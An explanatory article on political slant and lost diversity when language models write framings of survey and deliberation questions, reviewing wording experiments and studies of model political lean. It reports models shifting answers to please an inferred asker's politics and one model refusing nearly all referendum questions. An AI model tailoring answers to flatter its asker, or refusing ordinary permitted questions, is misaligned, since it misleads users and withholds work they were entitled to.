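# Political slant and loss of diversity when language models write the framings of value questions

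## What is a framed value question, and why are language models used to write them?

The answer to a value question depends on what people think is good or right, and not only on facts. For example, two people who agree on every fact about police phone searches can still disagree about whether the police should search phones without a warrant. Pollsters, governments and citizens' assemblies (randomly chosen groups of residents who meet to discuss a policy) have long worked with value questions. AI companies now ask the public such questions too, to help decide how their products should behave.

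Anyone who asks a question has to choose how to word it. The framing of a question is the choice of words and considerations used to present an issue. Question variants are different wordings of the same underlying question, and the designer is the person or organisation that decides what to ask and how to word it.

Take the question "Should an AI assistant report a user it suspects of planning a crime?" A designer could introduce it with public safety in mind (framing A) or with privacy in mind (framing B):

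> **Framing A:** Someone who plans to hurt other people may tell an AI assistant before anyone else knows. Should an AI assistant report a user it suspects of planning a crime?

> **Framing B:** People tell AI assistants things they would not tell a friend or a doctor. Should an AI assistant report a user it suspects of planning a crime?

The question itself is the same in both framings, and a respondent could accept both opening sentences as true. But a reader of framing A first pictures a victim, while a reader of framing B probably first pictures their own chat history.

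### How far wording moves answers

Survey researchers have run experiments on how question wording affects answers for more than eighty years. They split a sample at random, give each group a different wording, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg reported the following year that 62% would not allow the speeches, but only 46% would forbid them. Not allowing a speech is the same policy as forbidding it, so the 16-point gap comes from the harsher sound of "forbid". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a much larger gap in 1981, with a story about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Participants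 chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. When the certain result was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, but only 22% did when it was worded as "400 people will die".

Both of those experiments changed only how the same substance was described, whereas framings A and B each bring in a consideration that the other leaves out. The closest precedent is an experiment that Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault published in 2004. Kaufman (2018) recounts it in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, but grants that such academic examples may be contrived. The question was whether a hate group should be free to hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question began "Given the importance of free speech", and 45% were when it began "Given the risk of violence". A designer who used only one version could have reported either overwhelming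 support for the rally or majority opposition to it, depending on the version.

People can hold views of their own even when the framing of a question changes their answers. Free speech and the risk of violence are both real reasons, and a person who cares about both may honestly answer differently depending on which one the question mentions. When Sniderman and Theriault gave some respondents both considerations at once, those respondents tended to fall back on their own general principles. James Druckman found a similar result in 2004 with problems of the disease type. Participants who saw a single framing showed the familiar effect, but it shrank and often disappeared when they also read the opposite framing or discussed the problem in a group that included people who had first seen that opposite framing.

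The danger from framing is greatest in an ordinary survey, where each person reads one wording alone and answers in a few seconds. It is smaller in an assembly that argues for a weekend, but debate helps only if somebody raises the competing consideration, and the organisers' written material strongly influences whether anyone does.

### Why a designer wants many variants

The experiments give a designer a reason to write more than one version of a question. If 61% say yes under framing A and 58% under framing B, a majority favors reporting under either wording. If the figures are 75% and 40%, the designer has learned that many people are torn and that a single figure would be misleading.

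Two versions are also rarely enough. The crime-reporting question looks different again if it opens with a novelist whose research for a thriller sets off a false alarm, a teenager who makes a violent joke, a user whose crime is attending a banned protest, or a frightened wife asking how to get a weapon. Each version could also be worded more warmly or more coldly, with "report" or "inform on", "user" or "customer". Ten variants for each of a hundred issues makes a thousand texts to write.

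A language model can write many of these questions with little work from the designer. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) wrote 152 questions by hand on current British controversies. To generate each new question, they put a sample of ten of these into the prompt of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla and had it write a similar one, which they kept if it was not a duplicate. This expanded the set to 3,500 questions. The researchers then read them and removed those likely to draw extremist or discriminatory replies, about one in six, which left 2,922.

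The researchers needed that many questions because they were training a system and had to test it on topics that were not in its training data. They sorted the questions into 110 topics by similarity of meaning. One group of 25 concerned food taxes, and included both "Should there be a tax on junk food?" and "Should we remove all tax on food and groceries?" These are separate policies more than variants of one question, but they show how differently a model can approach a single topic when its examples are varied. The examples also limit how a model frames issues. Most of the seed questions began "Should we...?" or "Should the government...?", and a model that imitates them will tend to present every issue as a proposal for collective action.

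Survey professionals also use language models to write ordinary questionnaires. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) expect this to bring high productivity gains but also a risk of subtle inherited bias.

### Consultations in which a model drafted the material

The work by Bakker and colleagues led to the best-known case, the Habermas Machine, which its makers at Google DeepMind named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, including a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the population. A language model drafted candidate questions, which the researchers vetted to arrive at a set of about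 5,500. These included whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion in private, and a model then wrote statements meant to express what the group could agree on. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system put forward those with the best combined ranking. Members ranked these, criticised the winner, and received a revised set.

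To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each a mediator, who received training and was promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but they still received stronger endorsement after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters also thought the machine's statements were less likely to reflect the writer's personal opinion, but saw no difference in whether the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

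That is a fairly strong case for letting a model write, at least when it has the participants' own words to work from. It is weaker evidence for letting a model write the questions, for which it had only a handful of examples. Tessler and colleagues describe vetting the questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, but a question can pass that test and still favour one side. They did check the group statements for bias and concluded that it did not explain how participants' opinions moved, but by then participants had already answered the question as worded.

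OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used synthetic requests and model-written answers in the survey behind *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how a chatbot should respond to requests that touch on contested values, and OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For each request, participants ranked four possible answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to cover different realistic opinions on how best to respond. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model first listed points of view on what an ideal answer would be, and a model then wrote answers simulating those views. Participants could explain their rankings and propose criteria for a better answer, but they could rank only answers written by a model.

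One request in that dataset was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. It is a good example of framing because it mentions advantages but not disadvantages. Some participants wanted the chatbot to stick to the advantages and avoid moral commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted it to point out the drawbacks for women. They disagreed partly about whether to accept the framing. OpenAI listed the general problem among the study's limitations, acknowledging that the prompts it had selected in advance shaped the feedback it got.

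In a third design, the model works from what members of the public say. We the People is a project of Google's technology incubator Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a public opinion organisation. The organisers recruited five people from every congressional district in the United States, more than 2,400 in all according to the Napolitan Institute (2025). Participants talked about freedom and equality in their own words and voted on propositions that AI had generated from all the conversations, as described in Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*. One generated statement, quoted in Power 107's *AI polling*, defined equality as everyone having "the same opportunity to succeed based on their own efforts" and added that it was "not a guarantee of the same results". Many people would endorse the first half and hesitate over the second, but the statement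 joins the two. Starting from real conversations limits what the model can write, but it still has to choose what goes into each statement.

### What kind of writer a language model is

How a model makes these choices depends on how its developer trained it. The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, puts the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at around 500 billion words, which would take a person some 56,000 years to read. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If it is given ten policy questions, it will probably produce an eleventh, which is how Bakker and colleagues used Chinchilla. If it is given the start of an angry letter, it will continue the letter in an angry tone.

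Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model, and it turns a model that continues text into an assistant that does what users ask. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes preference tuning, in which raters (people or other models) pick the better of two answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they picked. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjusts the language model to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely. A newer method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

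Bakker and colleagues took unusual care to preserve a range of opinions. When they fine-tuned their model to write group statements, they kept only examples that participants had rated highly for quality, but ignored how many people agreed with them, so that a variety of stances would remain. Their reward model took each person's own opinion into account, and they used its scores to choose among 16 drafts rather than to train the language model. They contrast this with the usual practice, which treats human preferences as though everybody shared them. That assumption does little harm when the task is to summarise an article accurately, but it is much more of a concern when the task is to write about whether assistants should report their users.

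A designer who asks a chatbot for twenty wordings of a value question is using a model trained in the usual way. The wordings it returns can be politically slanted, too similar to one another, or both.

The first is slant, a consistent tendency of a text or set of texts to favour one political side. Suppose that sixteen of the twenty wordings dwell on victims and four on privacy. The sixteen may be well written and varied, each with a different crime and victim, but the set as a whole favours reporting. Judging how far its centre is off requires a chosen reference point, such as the spread of public opinion or a set of questions that people wrote.

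The second failure is lost diversity. Suppose instead that all twenty wordings give one clause to safety and one to privacy, then ask for the respondent's view. The set is balanced, but it repeats one idea twenty times and leaves out the novelist, the teenager and the banned protest. Counting distinct words may not reveal this, because a model can vary its vocabulary (lexical diversity) without varying the meaning (semantic diversity).

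The distinction between slant and lost diversity matters because fixing one can leave the other in place. Asking the model for two hundred wordings instead of twenty does nothing about slant if the extra ones lean the same way. Telling it to be balanced may correct the average slant but narrow the range further, since the easiest way to comply is to put the same two clauses in every version. Lost diversity is also harder to notice. A designer may spot slant by reading a single wording, but in a narrow set each wording looks fine by itself, and the problem is what they all leave out. If Druckman's result carries over, these omissions also affect respondents, who never see the competing considerations that would have weakened the framing's influence on them.

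## How biased are the questions that people write?

If a designer doesn't use a language model, people will write the questions instead. The designer therefore has to compare any slant in a model's questions with the slant in human-written ones, which researchers have measured in a few ways.

### Why researchers can measure only relative bias

Kaufman argues that nobody can follow the usual advice to write neutral questions, because all language carries political associations and politics has no agreed centre against which to measure a wording. A researcher can measure only how far apart two wordings are.

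The argument uses a simple model of how people answer. When person $i$ answers question $q$, the answer is the sum of three things:

$$y_{i,q} = \theta_i + \beta_q + \varepsilon_{i,q}$$

The first term, $\theta_i$, is the person's own preference. The second, $\beta_q$, is how much the wording shifts everyone's answers, and $\varepsilon_{i,q}$ is random error, such as a misreading. Across many respondents the errors roughly cancel, so the average answer is about $\bar\theta + \beta_q$. The pollster sees only that sum, so an average of 5 on a seven-point scale could mean a preference of 5 and no bias, or a preference of 4 and a bias of 1. A larger sample will not separate the two. Classic survey theory avoids this problem by assuming that $\beta_q$ is zero, an assumption Kaufman rejects.

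Now suppose that chance decides who reads wording $q_1$ and who reads $q_2$. The two groups then have the same average preference, apart from sampling luck, and subtracting one average from the other removes it:

$$\bar y_{q_1} - \bar y_{q_2} \approx \beta_{q_1} - \beta_{q_2}$$

This difference is the relative question bias. Kaufman expects that giving both wordings to the same people would understate it, because the first wording would affect their answers to the second.

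The model also treats the push as equal for everyone, which it probably isn't. Kaufman reported in *Estimating the Partisan Bias of Survey Questions*, a poster from the same project, that strong partisans and politically knowledgeable people respond more to partisan words. The subtraction still works, but it gives an average push for the kind of people in the sample.

The UK government's bill for the Brexit referendum originally asked "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The UK's Electoral Commission (2015) had researchers test this question in five focus groups and 89 interviews. People understood it, but some of them, and some campaigners, thought it was biased because it named only the option of remaining and made "yes" the answer for keeping the status quo. The Commission considered the question "not significantly leading", but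 it worried about the legitimacy of the result and recommended adding "or leave the European Union", with "remain" and "leave" as the answers.

Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* describes two polls that used split samples to compare the yes/no wording with wordings similar to the new one. The lead for staying in fell from 18 points to 10 in ICM's poll and from 27 to 18 in ComRes's. If an answer for "in" counts as +1, an answer for "out" as −1 and "don't know" as 0, the lead is the average answer, so the relative question bias was 0.08 or 0.09. The half-samples were small, but the two estimates agree well. They cannot show which wording came closer to what voters wanted. Leave won the vote in 2016 by under four points, so even half of that wording effect could have changed the result if it had lasted through the campaign.

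The Commission, an independent body with an established testing procedure, had itself suggested the yes/no wording in 2013 as one of two options, but later advised Parliament to change it.

### Can experts tell which way a question leans?

Split-sample tests are expensive. Kaufman estimates that comparing as few as five wordings can take several thousand respondents, so most designers rely on professional judgement instead. Kaufman compared that judgement with a computer program that mostly counts words.

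The program uses a method called Wordscores, which political scientists introduced in 2003. Kaufman trained it on more than 8 million speeches and press releases by members of Congress from 1994 to 2017, each labelled with a measure of how liberal or conservative its author's voting record was. If Democrats use the word "undocumented" 30 times in every 10,000 words and Republicans use it 10 times, the chance that a given use came from a Democrat is 75%. With Democrats at −1 and Republicans at +1, the word scores 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5. The score of a question is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often each appears, before a final rescaling. The method mostly ignores word order, and it picks up accidental patterns in word use. In a question about citizenship for undocumented immigrants, "way" and "become" both counted as conservative words.

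Kaufman then wrote 11 statements, three on gun checks, four on medical marijuana and four on refugees. Most of them paired a policy with a consideration, such as "Despite the high unemployment rate, we should accept more refugees into the US." About 1,000 people recruited online each saw one randomly chosen statement per issue and rated how much they agreed with it. Twelve political scientists and public opinion scholars ranked the statements on each issue from most liberal to most conservative, and so did the program.

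The program's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The experts' average ranking scored −0.16, slightly worse than guessing. The experts also barely agreed with one another, with average correlations of 0.003 on guns, 0.055 on marijuana and −0.033 on refugees.

Some of the experts' mistakes are understandable. They expected an appeal to avert a humanitarian crisis to draw the most liberal answers on refugees, but it drew the most conservative ones. The statement about "the economic benefits of immigration and cheaper labor" drew the most liberal answers, though the experts had placed it at the conservative end.

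This is a very small test. The program and the experts both ranked the gun statements perfectly, so the contrast between them rests on eight statements. The gun statements also cover two different policies, since one is about mental health checks and the other two are about background checks. The rankings that Kaufman prints give weaker correlations than the reported ones, about 0.36 for the program and −0.28 for the experts when the three issues are pooled. Perhaps Kaufman worked from unrounded scores. On marijuana and refugees taken separately, the program's printed ranks correlate with the measured ones at only 0.2. The paper has apparently not been through journal review, since the curriculum vitae of Kaufman (2023) still lists it as a draft.

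The program's success is doubtful, but the experts' disagreement is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the program. The measured rankings also look reliable, because Kaufman recruited respondents from two pools and both put the statements in the same order on all three issues. That would happen by chance about once in 3,500 tries.

Larger studies of a related skill, predicting which messages persuade people, have mixed results. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues. These professionals did no better than the public. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, by contrast, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven public health messages more accurately than laypeople did,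 although every group overestimated the effects. Expertise seems to help in some settings, but a colleague's judgment that a question is fair is still weak evidence that it is.

### Two decades of polls

Kaufman also ran the program on the archive of the Roper Center, which collects American polls. According to the paper's abstract, the archive holds almost one million questions, but the analysis covers 430,929 unique ones, from 2,109 organisations between 1994 and 2018.

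Six large news organisations, including CNN, CBS and the *New York Times*, were close to one another in the slant of their questions. In a wider comparison of 26 organisations, Fox News and Reuters used the most conservative language, and Harvard, Yale and the health organisation Kaiser used the most liberal. The Associated Press, Harris and Pew were nearest the average. Some of these differences come from subject matter, since Kaiser asks mainly about healthcare. Kaufman found that most of the 26 were on the conservative side of the average question and concluded that the industry's objectivity was in serious doubt. That conclusion is too strong, because the average is only the middle of the archive, and if many organisations are on one side of it, other questions must be on the other.

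The slant also varied by topic. Questions about abortion used conservative language throughout the period, and questions about education used liberal language. But the program measures whose vocabulary a question resembles, and Democrats talk about education more than Republicans do, so even a neutral question about schools would probably get a liberal score. Kaufman partly interprets the topic scores as signs of which party "owns" an issue. They are poor evidence that the wording changed anyone's answer.

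The questions about Barack Obama are more informative because the subject stays the same. The six news organisations compete with one another and have different politics, but from 2008 to 2016 they all moved towards more conservative language about Obama, while their questions on the economy hardly changed. The word "Obamacare", which scores +0.52, compared with +0.02 for "Obama", accounts for the rise in 2016.

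### Questions written for a cause

Some people who write questions want a particular answer. Christianity Today's *Same Sex Marriage Polls* describes a survey for the ADF, a conservative Christian legal group, in which 62% agreed that marriage should be "defined only as a union between one man and one woman". The statement did not mention same-sex couples, and Gallup and Pew were finding growing support for same-sex marriage at the time. The article also gives an example from the other side. In 2008 California voted on a measure whose sponsors described it as providing that "only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized". Jerry Brown, the state's Democratic attorney general, retitled it "Eliminates the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry".

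Sponsors can also slant the message of a poll by choosing what to ask about and which answer to announce. A poll by the free-speech group FIRE (2026) found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about government regulation. FIRE's headline was that Americans want free speech protected in AI regulation. In the same month, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, polled voters in eight states, and its *New Polling* reported that battleground voters want guardrails. The two headlines are compatible, and both groups may have reported their figures accurately, but a reader who saw only one would get a lopsided idea of what worries people.

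Wording can change poll results only so much, at least when the pollsters aren't advocating for a side. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys that ask about AI in different ways. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, though the size of each group depended on the answer options. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned.

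### How organisers frame a citizens' assembly

The main framing decision in an assembly is the remit, the question its members are asked to answer. Climate Assembly UK worked on how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. The French convention of the same period had to find ways of cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Both remits took a target as given, so members were not asked whether it was worth its cost. CAST (2021), a British research centre on climate and society, compared the two assemblies and concluded that design has an important influence on what an assembly recommends.

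Organisers know about the problem. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) advises them to include the trade-offs in the question, present a dilemma instead of promoting a solution, and test the remit on somebody outside the team. It also warns against yes/no questions and against the word "should" without a good reason, a rule that most of the seed questions by Bakker and colleagues would break. In *Myth*, the British participation charity Involve responds to the charge of rigging by saying that an advisory group with experts from all sides designs the information and that the organisers put all the evidence online. These safeguards protect the evidence more than the remit, which the commissioning body has often settled before the advisers meet.

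Evidence on the results is thin. *Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), from the centre-right think tank Policy Exchange, looked at assemblies that preceded a popular vote and found them poor predictors of the outcome, even when the organisers had no agenda. In 15 of 17 cases, the assembly favoured the progressive option more than voters did. A difference this consistent in direction is unlikely to be chance, but framing is only one possible cause. People who accept an invitation to an assembly differ from those who decline, and members hear days of evidence that voters don't.

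### Biases that writers share

It is tempting to think that human bias takes care of itself if enough different people write the questions. That is only partly true. Split the bias of writer $k$'s wording into a part $b$ that all the writers have in common and a part $d_k$ of that writer's own, so that $\beta_k = b + d_k$. The average bias of $K$ writers is then

$$b + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k$$

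If the personal parts are independent and centred on zero, the typical size of their average over $K$ writers shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so with a hundred writers it is about a tenth of what it is with one. The common part stays at $b$ however many writers there are. It also cancels in any comparison of two writers' wordings, since $\beta_1 - \beta_2 = d_1 - d_2$. A researcher can detect it only by comparing these writers' questions with one written in a different way.

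Kaufman's experiment probably contains a bias of this kind. All 11 items were statements to agree or disagree with, and agreeing was always the liberal answer. As *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023) explains, respondents are more likely to answer "agree", "true" or "yes" than the opposite, whatever the question. All the statements may therefore have drawn more liberal answers than an even choice between two policies would have, and comparing the statements with one another could not reveal this shared bias. The Scottish Government first drafted its independence question in the same form: "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" According to Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence*, the Electoral Commission had this draft tested on 265 people. The question on the 2014 ballot left out "Do you agree".

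A shared bias need not favour one party. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) describes a comparison between the results of statewide ballot measures since 1958 and the support estimated from polls. The polls overestimated support for both very liberal and very conservative measures. One suspected reason is that voters favour the status quo more than survey respondents do. If so, a liberal and a conservative pollster could check each other's questions without either noticing the bias.

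Some polls do have that kind of check. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly directed a May 2026 survey that included questions on AI, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*. Such a pair should catch wording that one party would find loaded, but will probably let through a premise that both parties accept.

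## Do language models lean politically, and how is that measured?

Researchers infer a language model's politics from what it writes. They give models questionnaires, ask them to decide real referendums, show their answers to panels of readers, and count the arguments on each side. Nearly all of these tests find that models lean left, but the results differ on how far, partly because the tests measure different things. For example, a model can give left-wing answers to a questionnaire and still present both sides fairly when asked to explain an issue.

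### Questionnaires

The most common tool is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10. One score runs from economic left to right, the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Many studies gave each model the quiz only a few times, with a single prompt.

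Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested how much a model's measured political lean depends on the prompt. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each in 300 sampled configurations that varied the language (14 in all), the instructions, and the order and labels of the answers. Averaged over the configurations, most of the models leaned left-libertarian, and the lean was clearer in the larger ones. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the answers to economic statements pointed left and the rest pointed right, whereas guessing would give an even split.

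The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, but exactly half of its answers leaned left, as random answers would. A score near zero can therefore come from moderate opinions, strong opinions that cancel out, or no opinions at all. Formatting can also produce a lean, since a model that always picks the first option gets an authoritarian score of +4.36 whatever the statements are about. Debevc and colleagues removed this effect by reversing the options and labels and averaging the results.

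Other details of the test moved the larger models too. Switching the language often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. To see how much of a score's instability comes from the prompt, write $C$ for the score and $s$ for the configuration. The total variance then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

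The variation in a model's score has two parts. The first is the model's uncertainty about its answer to a fixed prompt, and the second is how much its average score changes from one prompt to another. Researchers often set a model to give only its most probable answer, which removes the first part and makes the result perfectly repeatable. Debevc and colleagues found that this setting hardly changed the total for the four largest models, because their scores became more sensitive to the prompt. A repeatable score from one prompt can therefore be quite different from the score that a slightly reworded prompt would give.

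The researchers also told the models to answer as centrists. The largest Gemma model then chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for only 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left. A designer who asks a model to be moderate may get milder language with much the same political lean.

### Who seems to be asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) suspected that models adjust their answers to the person they appear to be talking to. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test and two question sets from the Pew Research Center. One of the Pew sets had 1,540 items that Pew had already put to the American public, so the researchers could check whether a model's answer to each item was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

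All six models leaned left on all three tests. On the Pew items, they were closer to Democrats 57–63% of the time, and on the 500 items that divided the parties most, 70–77% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel then added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left when measured by the average distance between the model's answers and those of party supporters, and roughly three times as large when measured by the raw shares.

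A further test suggests why. The researchers asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". When the asker gave no identity, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the asker claimed to be progressive. When asked who the asker was likely to be, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. A designer who asks a model to draft survey questions closely fits that description.

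The added sentence is ambiguous, since a model could take "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this cannot be the whole explanation but accept that it probably plays some part. Their own data also weaken the idea that models lean left mainly to please an imagined academic, because the answers moved right less than a tenth as much for a retiree or an "ordinary American" as they did for the conservative.

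A model's measured ideology may depend heavily on whether the prompt tells it what politics to adopt, and little on how a question is worded. That would reconcile two 2026 studies with nearly opposite results. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* used contexts designed to cover the whole political range, and found that context explained 88–96% of the variation in measured ideology and the choice of model less than 3%. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, by Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, tested changes of phrasing, and reportedly found that the model explained over 90% of the variation and phrasing under 2%.

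The effect of rewording a prompt depends on what researchers measure. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the prompt's language accounts for 62% of the systematic variation in political neutrality, and the model accounts for 12%. This systematic variation is only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% is variation among the ten prompts that the researchers used for the same model, topic and language.

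### Real decisions instead of principles

Political quizzes ask about principles and proposals in the abstract. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to such questions with their answers on referendums in Switzerland, where citizens vote on federal laws several times a year. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates, all 66 models fell to the left of the average member of parliament. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums and asked them to answer yes or no. On the questionnaire, the eight models in the comparison agreed with the Social Democrats more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte more, by 22 points.

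This is good evidence that a quiz score does not carry over to other tasks, but weaker evidence that models are centrists. The answer scale changed from four options to two, and the models may have learned the results of many of the referendums in training. GPT-5.4 matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. A ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the time in the main condition, so Barmettler could not place it.

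Chatbots' judgments of American presidents' decisions were far more partisan. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reports how recent chatbots, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini Flash 3.6, scored 40 presidential actions from September to October 2026. They rated each action's long-term effect on the country from −5 to +5, under instructions to rely on evidence and not on political judgement. Barack Obama's actions averaged +2.65 and Joe Biden's +2.04, while Donald Trump's averaged −0.67 for his first term and −2.95 for his second. Every chatbot ranked the four administrations in the same order.

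Vasilyev treats this agreement as a sign of robustness and does not try to explain the low scores for Trump. The models could agree because the evidence supports their scores or because they share a bias, and comparing them with one another cannot show which. Claude Opus 5 also helped to choose the 40 actions. Vasilyev cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that found a small drift to the right in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over 36 weeks, so the lean may be shrinking, at least by some measures.

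### What readers see

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers 24 models gave to 30 political questions. The respondents didn't see the models' names. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they compared answers, said whether one, both or neither was biased, and gave the direction of any bias. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 assessments, or 18 per person.

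*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both parties' supporters saw nearly all the models as slanted towards Democrats. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker slant in those of seven. Because Democrats noticed it too, the slant is more than a Republican complaint. In one answer that readers judged left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

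The ranking of companies was less stable. In the original study, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models available in late summer 2025, Elon Musk's Grok came out furthest left, as Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes. In this repeat, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five models. But *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that found Grok to be the only right-leaning model of eight.

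Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. Readers, especially Republicans, then saw less slant, and readers rated the neutral answers as better. These answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful consideration" more often. In Hall's later data, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality, even above answers that favoured their own party.

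This method measures something close to what matters to a designer, since respondents will be readers too. But it can measure only the slant that readers notice. In Kaufman's experiment, professional judges could not tell which way a statement would move people's answers, and there is little reason to expect the public to do better. An instruction that makes a text look neutral may therefore not remove all of its effect on respondents.

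### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put the same researchers' questions to six newer models (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one, or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the other models' left-only shares as 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the remaining 93%. Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises its conservative principles.

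The main objection is to the word limit. A model can fit one argument into 30 words, or two very short ones, and few people who ask a chatbot about the death penalty want so short an answer. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, replied that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said that it could not replicate the result. The 80% figure probably overstates how one-sided GPT-5.5 is in a normal conversation. The objection is weaker for survey questions because they are short. Framings A and B of the crime-reporting question are 29 and 27 words long. If a model drops one side when space is tight, a designer who asks it for short wordings has reason to worry.

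The choice of questions also affected the scores. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini argued both sides, and no other model argued for conquest. Gemini therefore earned credit for balance by including an argument that few people of either party would make.

### The developers' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines the goal as giving opposing views equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test pairs prompts that ask for opposite things. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the Act weakens healthcare. A grading model checks whether both requests got equally full answers. Fortune (2025) reports most of the scores in the table below, and higher scores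 mean more even-handed answers. The last column shows how newer models from the same companies did in the *Post*'s test.

| Company | Anthropic's even-handedness score, 2025 | Left-leaning arguments only, *Washington Post*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
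| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

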